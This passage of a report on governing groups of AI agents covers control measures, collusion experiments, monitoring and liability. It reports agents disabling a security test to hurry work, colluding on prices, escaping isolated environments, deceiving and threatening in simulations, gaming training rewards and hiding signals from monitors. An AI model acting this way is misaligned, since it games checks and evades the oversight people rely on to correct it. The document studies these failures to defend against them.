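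The two hundred assistants fall under singular governance, even if the company rents the model from a developer. That would change if they started dealing with a supplier's agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may overlook this change if it built its system to deal with people.

The framework grew out of earlier work by the same Australian organisation, the Gradient Institute. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) covers only agents run by one organisation. It identifies six ways such groups fail: errors cascade, agents misunderstand messages, similar models share weaknesses, agents conform to one another, agents misjudge what others know, and their goals partly conflict. It concentrates on unreliable agents, which it describes as the main problem for most organisations at the time, and leaves supervision of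 models presumed hostile to a separate field of research.

The 2026 report adds the other two tiers and suggests controls for most failures. It does not prescribe any of them, because the right choice depends on how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. It also examines four management practices that are harder to apply to groups of agents.

Attribution means finding out which agent caused an outcome and who is answerable for it. Better logs help when the record is incomplete, but they cannot reveal a culprit when the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable.

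Authorisation means making sure each agent acts with someone's permission. Agents tend to treat requests from other agents as legitimate, so an agent without permission to do something can get another agent to do it. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem.

Oversight means people can follow what the agents are doing and intervene. Reviewers who face too many requests begin to approve them by reflex. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar problem from spring 2026. The company was producing simulated tasks for training models faster than it could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct automated warnings as false alarms.

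Evaluation means checking, before and during use, that the agents are fit for their purpose.

### A software release under per-agent controls

Suppose the company plans to release new payment software on Friday. It has tested one assistant thoroughly, capped each assistant's spending and kept a separate log for each. Coding assistants may change code and tests but not publish anything, while a release assistant may publish software but not change it.

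A slow security test is delaying a coding assistant's work, so the assistant marks the test as optional, which its permissions allow. A reviewing assistant sees that the software passes all the required tests and approves it. The release assistant receives a message that the software is ready and publishes it with a flaw that the slow test would have caught. No assistant has exceeded its permissions or budget, and each logged step looks reasonable by itself.

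A person might have noticed the problem. But if each assistant makes 30 changes a day and a careful check of each change takes five minutes, checking everything would take 500 hours a day. When the company learns of the flaw, it stops the coding assistant, but the test is still optional and three subagents that the assistant started are still working.

The per-agent controls did prevent some harm. No coding assistant could publish software directly, and testing would have exposed a model that often wrote insecure code. Making individual agents more reliable also makes the group more reliable. In Barrak's study of a planner, an executor and a critic working in sequence, cited by Reid and colleagues, a flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. This supports the milder version of the fifth premise, that safeguards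 for single agents catch many failures but can miss one spread across agents that each follow their own rules.

### The same release under group controls

The company can add controls on the relations between assistants or on the group as a whole. Each control addresses one of the premises but also makes some useful cooperation harder.

| Control | Premise it answers | What the company gives up |
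|---|---|---|
| Identities and permissions | Harmless parts can combine into harm | Quick delegation between assistants |
| Separate teams and workspaces | Coordination makes a group more capable | Shared discoveries and informal help |
| Limits on numbers and total spending | Coordination makes a group more capable | Extra assistants for a large job |
| Different models | Copies fail together | The ease with which copies understand one another |
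| A reporting channel | Groups can stay silent | Work time lost to reports and false alarms |
| A stop for the whole group | Halting one agent leaves the others running | Good work in progress |
| Tests of the whole group | Harmless parts can combine into harm | Freedom to rearrange the group without new tests |

Reid and colleagues recommend giving every instance its own identity, linked to a named person who is responsible for it. An agent that delegates a task should pass on only the permissions the task needs. Immediately before carrying out a sensitive action, an agent should check that someone with authority has approved it. In the example, the release assistant would check who had made the security test optional, find that no authorised person had agreed, and refuse to publish.

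Separating assistants makes it harder for willing ones to find one another. Suppose again that a harmful release takes three willing assistants and that each has an independent 1% chance of being willing. If all two hundred can reach one another, the chance that at least three are willing is about 32%. If the company divides them into ten teams of 20 that cannot communicate, the three must belong to the same team, and the chance falls to about 1%. But if a shared cause has a 1% chance of making all the assistants willing at once, the chance that enough of them can cooperate is 1% whether or not the company divides them.

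The teams still have to combine their code, so the company could give each team its own copy of the repository and check changes when the copies merge. It could also replace free-form messages with forms, which Reid and colleagues consider one of the most effective controls. In their example, an assistant asks a booking agent in plain text for a flight, and the booking agent wrongly guesses the departure airport and books business class. With a form, the booking agent sees that those fields are empty and asks. But assistants can then tell one another only what the form has room for, so a useful warning might not get through.

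Separating agents does not always make them less useful. At the simulated clinic, teams running on Opus 5 did better when their agents could read shared notes but not send messages.

The company can also limit how many assistants run at once, how much they spend together and how often they request a shared service. A group limit of $5,000 a day would prevent the larger total spending that two hundred separate limits of $100 allow. Such limits restrict the damage that misbehaving assistants can do, but do not prevent the misbehaviour. They would also restrict useful projects, such as Anthropic's use of 45 agents to search for software flaws.

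Using different models makes shared blind spots less likely, but the evidence suggests the gain is limited. Reid and colleagues cite a test of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues (not the group that studied the scaling of teams). When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time.

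A group of agents running on different companies' models can also come to share a false belief. In mid-2025, this happened in AI Village, a public experiment in which such agents share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked for the list, an agent running on Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. These are old models, but a newer model could also trust a file just because another agent had created it. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its author and the evidence behind it.

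The company would give each assistant a way to contact a person and an explicit instruction to report certain problems, such as a disabled security test. It could then plant known faults and count how many the assistants report. Reid and colleagues propose a similar check on human reviewers, and they also propose capping the reviewers' workload by slowing the agents down when the queue gets too long. No published experiment appears to show whether agents in an unsanctioned group would use a reporting channel.

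People can't read every change, so the company could have them check only changes that are risky or hard to reverse. If those make up 2% of the 6,000 daily changes, checking takes ten hours a day instead of 500. But someone has to realise in advance that making a test optional is one of the changes to check.

Stopping the group takes more than ending one run. Reid and colleagues want every orchestrator to shut down its subagents when it shuts down, with automatic time limits in case that fails. The company would also restore an earlier version of the repository, so that the security test is required again, and clear any notes that could lead later runs to repeat the mistake. Staff may hesitate to order a full stop because it interrupts assistants that have done nothing wrong. The company can make the decision easier by agreeing beforehand who may order a stop and on what evidence.

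### Testing the whole group

The company would ideally find the dangerous combination before Friday. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each exposing the company to slightly more potential harm:

1. simple simulations that show how the agents interact;
2. tests under realistic conditions in an isolated environment;
3. a small pilot in real use, with extra human oversight;
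4. full use with continued monitoring.

A surprising result at any stage is a reason to investigate before going on. A stage can also fail to reveal a problem. Extra supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once the supervision is reduced. Short simulations can miss behaviour that takes time to develop, and OpenAI's agents were more likely to use their message board the longer they could reason.

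Since simulations are imperfect, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the assistants publish a flawed release in 2% of simulations, a company with moderate confidence in its simulation might use a factor of five and plan for a 10% failure rate. This method does not help when a simulation shows no failures, because any multiple of zero is zero.

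Ruling out rare failures takes many test runs. To be 95% confident that a failure happens in fewer than 1% of runs, the company needs about 300 runs without one. That means 300 assistant-runs for a single assistant, but 60,000 for the whole group of 200. Even a small change to the instructions can alter the group's behaviour enough to require new tests. Testers can find some failures sooner by deliberately causing problems, such as removing a subagent or giving two assistants contradictory results.

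Reid and colleagues (2026) advise starting with a few agents and adding more as trust in the controls grows. This saves money, but results from a few agents may not hold for many. In the naming game, small and large groups running on the same model could settle on opposite words, so the company needs at least some tests with all two hundred assistants.

Reid and colleagues say that how to test groups of agents is still an open problem, with no established methods. The agents adapt to one another, and the connections between them may change once they are in use. Risk assessors also have to approve systems whose possible actions nobody can list in advance. People could instead approve the agents' plans as they arise. They could also give an agent more responsibility as it builds up a good record, as an employer would with an apprentice, although nobody can hold an agent to account in the same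 way.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the summer's incidents, both companies announced stronger isolation and wider monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI says it isolated its agents more strictly from the internet and other systems, and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. Removing shared services is partly a control on coordination, because the agents had first exchanged notes through one.

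OpenAI also requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If the monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored models. At that rate, a company that spent $20,000 a day running two hundred assistants would spend about $4,000 a day more to monitor them.

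The monitors look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's list does not mention contact between agents meant to work separately, the warning sign its staff failed to recognise in June.

Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests and resumed them with monitors that can block a suspicious action, end the task and alert a person. It asks outside testers to specify exactly which actions the agents may take and to confirm that every task has a solution. That confirmation would guard against impossible tasks like those that led agents to seek help in July. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer of 150 product engineers to security work as part of the response, but Anthropic says the transfer was part of a security effort that began in April, before the incidents.

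Some of the changes have been tested. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replaying a small number of past cases in which a model had misbehaved during long tasks. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the tests covered only one model working on long tasks, and OpenAI ran and judged them itself.

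Anthropic tested whether flawed training tasks make a model more dangerous. It trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or left room for it, then put the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model attacked simulated companies to get a higher score. It misbehaved more than the same model had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This is good evidence that bad training tasks can cause such behaviour, but it does not show that they caused the incidents.

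OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, teams of AI agents tested the defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI acknowledges that the agents escaped their environments and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses they found. METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses on 22 October and said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for those.

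Using teams of agents to attack the defences is a form of group testing, and it found problems that remained after the changes announced in August. None of these results shows how often groups of agents now coordinate without permission, or whether the agents in them would report it.

### Safety cases and outside investigations

OpenAI has also proposed that developers should have to justify continuing to train a powerful model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from industries where failures can kill people.

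OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, extends the idea from deployment to training. It calls for structured safety documentation that covers technical safeguards, operating practices and investigations of misalignment before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still working on a framework when it published the proposal, three days before it resumed training.

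For the two hundred assistants, a safety case could start from the claim that no combination of them can publish payment software without a person's approval. The company would need evidence that the permission checks work when one assistant makes a request of another, that reviewers notice planted faults, and that a shutdown reaches every subagent. Arguments that each assistant is safe by itself would not establish the claim.

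METR wants outside researchers to lead investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants them to ask whether different instances colluded, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and what in their training caused the behaviour. The investigators would need to run the models involved, search the training data and interview staff.

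The investigation of the July attack met only part of this standard, because the investigators could not run the research model and did not examine its training. Anthropic said in August that it was planning an independent review with METR.

METR also wants companies to keep systematic records of less serious incidents. Its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Reid and colleagues see a similar need among companies that use agents, because public databases mostly contain dramatic failures, while companies keep the subtler ones to themselves. A company that has never seen its assistants coordinate without permission could learn from one that has, but the second company may worry that sharing what happened would hurt its reputation.

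### The training dilemma

Developers would need to rely less on controls around agents if they could train the agents to cooperate without colluding. But training agents to cooperate can undermine training them not to collude, and vice versa. OpenAI suspects that its models were too ready to listen to other agents in July because it had trained them to work as subagents. Anthropic, by contrast, attributed Claude's lies and threats in a business simulation partly to training it to resist hostile agents.

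Suppose an assistant receives the message "Skip the security test, the release is urgent." The company wants it to check whether anyone with authority approved the request. An assistant trained to cooperate might skip the test. One trained to resist other agents might refuse, but it might also refuse a legitimate instruction from the orchestrator or undo other agents' work.

Permission checks can settle that question without relying on the assistant's judgement, which makes the dilemma less severe. They do not remove the dilemma, because agents can collude using only the permissions they have. For example, a seller can match a competitor's price, and an assistant can tell another how to fool a test, without any special access.

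Developers could also penalise agents in training whenever a monitor finds signs of collusion in their messages, but the agents may learn to hide the signs and keep colluding. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend keeping both the messages and the monitors' scores out of the training reward. Anthropic likewise modified its monitor for training so that models would have no incentive to evade it. This protects the monitoring, but developers give up the most direct way of training agents not to collude.

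Anthropic's experiment with flawed training tasks suggests repairing the tasks as another control. If agents misbehave together because training has taught them to value a high score above everything else, this could weaken that motive without making the agents worse at working together. Anthropic has not reported testing this on groups of agents. Repairing the tasks might do little about the seller agents in Anthropic's pricing game, which colluded while following their instructions.

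## Controls on agents with different owners

When one of the company's two hundred coding assistants deals with a supplier's agent, the company doesn't control every agent involved, and sometimes it can't tell who owns the other one. In the July attack, the agents all belonged to OpenAI, but control was still divided because they had entered Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could block the agents from its systems but couldn't stop them running. OpenAI could have stopped them, but it didn't yet know they were its own.

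### What no single owner can do

A flight from Sydney to Singapore passes between two national regulators and two air traffic control systems. Reid and colleagues point out that this is routine because both countries follow a shared international framework. Organisations whose agents deal with one another similarly need to agree on what the agents may do and share infrastructure such as message formats and a way to identify agents. Without common rules, the buyer's and seller's agents can interpret a field labelled "deadline" differently.

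The record of events is also split, because each organisation logs its own agents and nobody can join the logs without a shared way of identifying agents. Each owner can sign its logs, but a signature only proves that the owner stands by them, not that they are true. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey, adds that long chains of delegation can obscure who originally authorised an action.

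Mistakes are harder to reverse when agents have different owners. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, notices during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and corrects the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller may already have shipped the goods, and the company has to go through the marketplace's dispute process. If a failure spreads across several platforms, no operator can halt it alone. Reid and colleagues also consider it unclear what legal protection an operator would have if halting the failure interrupted everyone else's business.

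Separate ownership also changes incentives. The company usually suffers if its own assistants collude, but if rival sellers' agents collude on prices, the sellers profit at their customers' expense. Those sellers then have little reason to look for collusion, so Reid and colleagues want the shared agreement to require monitoring.

### General ability spread across a network

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, considers a larger danger than collusion on prices. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perform any task that people routinely perform. Tomašev and colleagues think it may first appear in a network of narrower agents, which they call a patchwork AGI. Most safety research instead assumes that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release.

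In one example, a network of agents produces a financial report. One agent finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and an orchestrator combines the results. None of them could produce the report alone. If such a network covered enough kinds of work, it could have general ability even if no single agent did.

Tomašev and colleagues argue, mainly on economic grounds, that general ability could emerge from a network of specialized agents. The strongest model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists, and common communication standards make those specialists easy to combine. General ability might build up slowly or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator, and it might go unnoticed because nobody set out to build it. To detect it, Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks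 no member can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

Part of this argument is out of date. The paper noted that most models could not complete software tasks that take a person three hours, but by July 2026 OpenAI's agents were working for days. As single models improve, general ability depends less on combining specialists. The proposed safeguards do not depend on general ability coming from combined specialists, however, because agents well short of AGI can also collude.

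### How a market would check one transaction

Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade inside a market that is wholly or partly closed off from the internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. A completely closed market would be safest but of little practical use. In a partly closed one, every channel to the outside is defined and monitored, and people approve consequential actions before they take effect. The market's rules are one of four layers of defence, along with minimum safety standards for each agent, active monitoring, and outside institutions such as courts and insurers.

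Suppose the company wants to pay a supplier's agent $5,000 to test its payment software. The proposal would lead to checks like these:

1. **Identity:** both agents present a cryptographic identifier that the market has tied to a verified legal owner.
2. **Role:** the supplier's agent has registered as a software tester, so it can run tests but cannot open the customer database.
3. **Reputation and stake:** the company's agent looks up the supplier's past conduct, and the supplier's agent deposits a bond of, say, $10,000.
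4. **Contract:** a program stores the payment terms, along with limits on data and computing power.
5. **Judgement:** an AI judge compares the test report with the contract. If the report passes, the program pays. If it fails, the program withholds payment and alerts an overseer.
6. **Record:** the market writes each step to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed.

If an independent AI overseer later finds that the supplier's agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes to the company or to an insurance pool. This deters cheating only if the chance of being caught is high enough. Suppose the bond is $10,000 and the supplier could save $3,000 by faking the tests. A 50% chance of losing the bond would cost the supplier $5,000 on average, which is more than it would save, but a 20% chance would cost only $2,000, so cheating would be profitable.

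These checks would probably catch a supplier that sent an empty report, but they would have more trouble catching a coalition whose individual transactions were all in order. For example, three suppliers' agents might watch one another's prices and settle on $5,000 for work that costs them $2,000, much as the sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment matched prices without exchanging messages. Every identity would be genuine, every test would be thorough, and the judge would pass every report.

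Tomašev and colleagues would also monitor the whole market for warning signs such as price-fixing or circular payments, with circuit breakers that slow or pause trading when something looks wrong. But three suppliers charging the same price might be competing honestly if they have the same costs. A coalition could also spread a harmful project across agents with different permitted roles. Barriers between parts of the market would force some of their requests through a monitored gateway, but the monitor would still have to recognise that the combination of requests was dangerous. Tomašev and colleagues present these controls as a design, and acknowledge that many parts are not yet fully developed.

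### Public rules with automatic penalties

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, respond to DeepMind's call for ways to govern whole systems of agents. They argue that training cannot guarantee good behaviour, because a model may learn goals its developer did not intend and treat safety rules as optional when they obstruct those goals. Agents that each seem aligned may also drift into collusion when they interact. They propose keeping the training but adding institutions outside the models to make compliance an agent's best option, whatever its goals.

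Their main tool is a governance graph, a public map of the standings an agent can have and the events that move it from one to another. An agent in good standing might receive a warning when evidence of collusion appears, then a fine, then a suspension. It can regain good standing by changing its behaviour. Since the map is public, agents can know the consequences in advance, and outsiders can check whether a penalty followed the rules.

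A companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, expresses the aim as a condition:

p × S ≥ Δπ

Here p is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a penalty, S is the expected cost of that penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from collusion in each round. Collusion doesn't pay if the expected penalty, pS, is at least as large as Δπ. This assumes that p is the chance of a penalty in each round. If p covers several rounds, pS has to match or exceed the extra profit from all of them.

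### Two firms that divide a market

That companion paper, *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), tests the idea in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. It builds on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024; not the Lin who described Cursor's agents). Two firms could each make two products, and each firm had lower costs for a different one.

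In Lin and colleagues' version, each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity of it produced. If the firms compete in both products, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, sells them at about 63 and earns about 1,444 per round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can produce 60 units, charge 70 and earn 1,800. Either firm could then earn another 200 in a round by also selling the other's product, so the division lasts only if neither does. Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 settled into this division in all ten runs with these costs, without exchanging messages.

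Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used three newer models, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They paired each model with a copy of itself and with each of the others, which made six pairings. Each pairing played 15 times under each of three conditions:

- **No rules:** the agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- **Written ban:** the agents' instructions also contained a fixed text that forbade collusion and dividing the market.
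- **Enforced rules:** a program looked for signs of collusion in the public market data, and a second program issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Each round, the agents received a notice with their current standing and advice on how to recover it.

The enforcement programs never changed the quantities an agent proposed, though a suspended firm could not produce anything. The researchers then measured how much the firms specialised and how much one firm dominated each product, and compared both with what competition would produce. They used this comparison to rate each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). A complete division of the market in the example above would count as severe.

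| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The average was 1.28 levels lower with enforced rules than with no rules. This drop is also about 1.28 times the typical spread between runs, and statisticians usually call any ratio above 0.8 a large effect. All six pairings improved. A test that treats each pairing as one observation gives a p-value of 0.03, the lowest possible with six pairings.

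With the written ban, Grok-4 Fast's collusion fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. This counts against the hope that agents from different developers will keep one another from colluding, at least in this game.

The drop in collusion is large, but the experiment measured it with much the same signs that triggered the penalties. Agents that learned to avoid those signs would appear to collude less even if they kept prices high in some other way. Total profit fell by 16%, but fines account for part of that, so lower profits do not prove that customers paid less. The rules also did not deter every violation. The program penalised at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, nearly five per run.

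### Why a written ban may not be enough

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that written prohibitions do not reliably constrain agents under pressure to optimise. A ban leaves the profits from collusion unchanged, so an agent told both to maximise profit and not to collude has conflicting instructions. A large enough fine removes this conflict by making collusion unprofitable.

In the worked example, dividing the market brings each firm an extra 356 per round. The experiment's lowest fine was 35% of the round's profit, or 630 for a firm earning 1,800. This fine makes collusion unprofitable if the firm expects it in at least 56% of rounds. The next fine, 75%, would be 1,350 and makes collusion unprofitable if the firm expects it in at least about 26% of rounds.

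The notices may also explain part of the result. Even a competing firm makes more of its cheaper product, so an agent under the written ban might have believed it was complying. Agents under enforced rules learned from the notices when they had gone too far and how to recover. The three conditions do not separate the effect of the fines from that of this feedback, but a condition with notices and no fines would help do so.

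The comparison favoured enforcement in other ways too. The researchers adjusted the penalties in trial runs before the main experiment, but used one fixed text for the ban. All three models were relatively small and cheap, and larger ones might follow a written ban more faithfully. The results show that this set of penalties and notices worked better than this text, but they don't show that written rules in general don't work.

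A market with two firms, no messages and one kind of decision is also much simpler than real trade, which involves contracts, private information and firms that come and go. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues want to test larger markets and firms that can communicate. They also warn that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds.

### What security costs

Stronger controls can make agents worse at their work. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) calls this loss the "multi-agent security tax". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives an example in which agents worked together to program simple games. Researchers had every message reworded to disrupt any hidden signals between the agents. The results below are from 50 attempts with each method.

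| | Succeeded | Partly succeeded | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 15 | 19 | 16 |
| Rewritten messages | 4 | 16 | 30 |
| Messages rewritten with context in mind | 3 | 14 | 33 |

Failures roughly doubled, and some capacity for hidden signals remained. An owner would be paying a high price for weak protection.

Other defences interfere much less with agents' useful work. In a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents, Peigné and colleagues gave each agent an invented memory of refusing a malicious instruction and warning the others about it. The share of runs without an explosion rose from 76.7% to 90%, and the agents accepted about 87% of unusual but harmless requests, as before. In a travel-planning system, filters on incoming requests, private data and proposed actions cut leaks of private data from 70% to under 2%, and the assistant could still do its job.

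When agents have different owners, security also conflicts with privacy, because a central monitor needs to see interactions that may reveal a company's prices, plans or customers. Schroeder de Witt calls for better privacy-preserving technology. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. A similar approach might help detect collusion, although a monitor that receives only summaries could miss a coalition that the full records would reveal.

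### Owners that stay outside

An owner that adopts these controls pays for them, but much of the benefit goes to others. If safer agents are slower and more expensive, careless competitors may win their customers. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this danger and propose safety certificates that would let certified agents charge more. Insurers could also require certain controls before covering an agent, and market operators could refuse entry to agents without a verified owner.

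These measures work only if owners want access to the market. A company could require its suppliers to join, but someone who runs an agent on their own computer can stay out. Reid and colleagues note that it is not obvious who would issue identities to such agents. Tomašev and colleagues hope that international agreements will leave no safe havens, which implies that participation should not be entirely voluntary.

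Until then, the company can protect itself by treating every unknown agent as potentially hostile. It can give its own agents narrow goals and few permissions when they deal with unknown agents, and require human approval for large purchases. These restrictions limit the harm a hostile coalition can do to the company, but they don't protect others, and they make the company's agents less useful.

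### Cheap identities

A bad reputation deters an agent only if the agent has to keep it. If a new identity costs $10 and cheating a customer earns $1,000, an agent can cheat and then return under a new identity. It can also create many identities that praise one another, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to only about 17,000 people. That is an average of nearly 90 agents per person, though many people may have had innocent reasons for running several.

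Proponents respond that identities should be harder to obtain. Tomašev and colleagues would tie every agent's identity to a verified legal owner, including agents created by other agents. A reputation system could then count ninety favourable reviews from one owner's agents as one review, or ignore them. Bonds also help, because an agent that returns under a new identity has to deposit another bond.

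This is technically feasible, but owners have to trust whoever issues the identities. Reid and colleagues compare the problem with secure websites, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. They know of no equivalent for agents. They add that language models overweight praise when summarising an agent's reputation, so a reputation system also needs to encourage criticism and allow audits. In August 2026 they found no deployed system that both resisted false identities and corrected this bias.

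Even with a reliable identity, an agent can behave well through many small transactions and then cheat on a large one. Requiring a bond that grows with the value of the deal offers some protection, but it favours owners with money to tie up.

### Judges that might collude

A market that relies on AI judges and overseers also has to prevent them from colluding with the agents they check. If the judge of the software tests runs on the same model as the supplier's agent, both may miss the same errors. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to provide the judges and assess them strictly, with trained people able to investigate and intervene. They also warn that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take control of the market's central systems and turn off its safeguards or use them as weapons.

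Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoid part of the problem because their detector uses fixed calculations rather than a language model that the firms' agents could try to persuade. The program that imposes penalties can do only what the public rules allow, and it records every step. But their market produces simple numbers, and a fixed calculation can't determine whether, for example, a security test was thorough. The more complicated the work, the more the institution has to rely on AI judges or on people who have time to check.

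The two proposals also disagree about secrecy. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues publish their rules and thresholds so that agents know how to comply and outsiders can check each penalty. Tomašev and colleagues would hide some of the conditions that trigger an intervention, as financial auditors do, because agents may learn to stay just inside a published limit. However, hidden conditions make it harder for owners to tell whether the overseer is fair. As a compromise, the overseer could publish the rules and penalties but let an independent auditor choose some of the checks in secret.

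### Who is liable for joint harm

When several owners' agents cause harm together, someone has to decide who pays. Suppose the two agents in the earlier example, one that can read customer records and one that can send files, have different owners and together cause a leak that costs the company $1 million. One method from game theory, the Shapley value, assigns each agent the average harm it adds across every order in which the agents could join. Neither agent could have caused the leak alone, so each gets half the blame, or $500,000.

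Methods that measure how much each agent contributed to a leak do not show which agent was at fault. One agent may have set up the leak while the other carried out what looked like a routine request. Schroeder de Witt warns that these methods also assume cooperative goals and honest participation, and that malicious agents may disguise their contributions. He would combine the methods with signed records and ways of tracing causes.

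Tomašev and colleagues think legal structures similar to those in corporate law could work for groups of agents. Corporate law can hold a firm liable as a whole without first dividing the blame among its employees. But a firm has assets, managers and a registered address, while agents with different owners may form a group for only a few hours. Compulsory insurance or a pool of bonds could at least compensate victims while the owners dispute who was responsible.

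Owners who trade under a shared agreement can settle some of this beforehand. The terms that Reid and colleagues list for such an agreement include the division of liability, arbitrators, standards of evidence and periods in which either side can cancel. Owners in open environments have no such contract.

Some systems already in use help to establish who acted. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and the payment companies on both sides of a purchase see that an agent made it rather than the cardholder. This helps when a buyer disputes a single purchase. It would not by itself divide responsibility among three suppliers whose agents had kept prices high by watching one another. Each supplier could truthfully say it had only told its agent to maximise profit.
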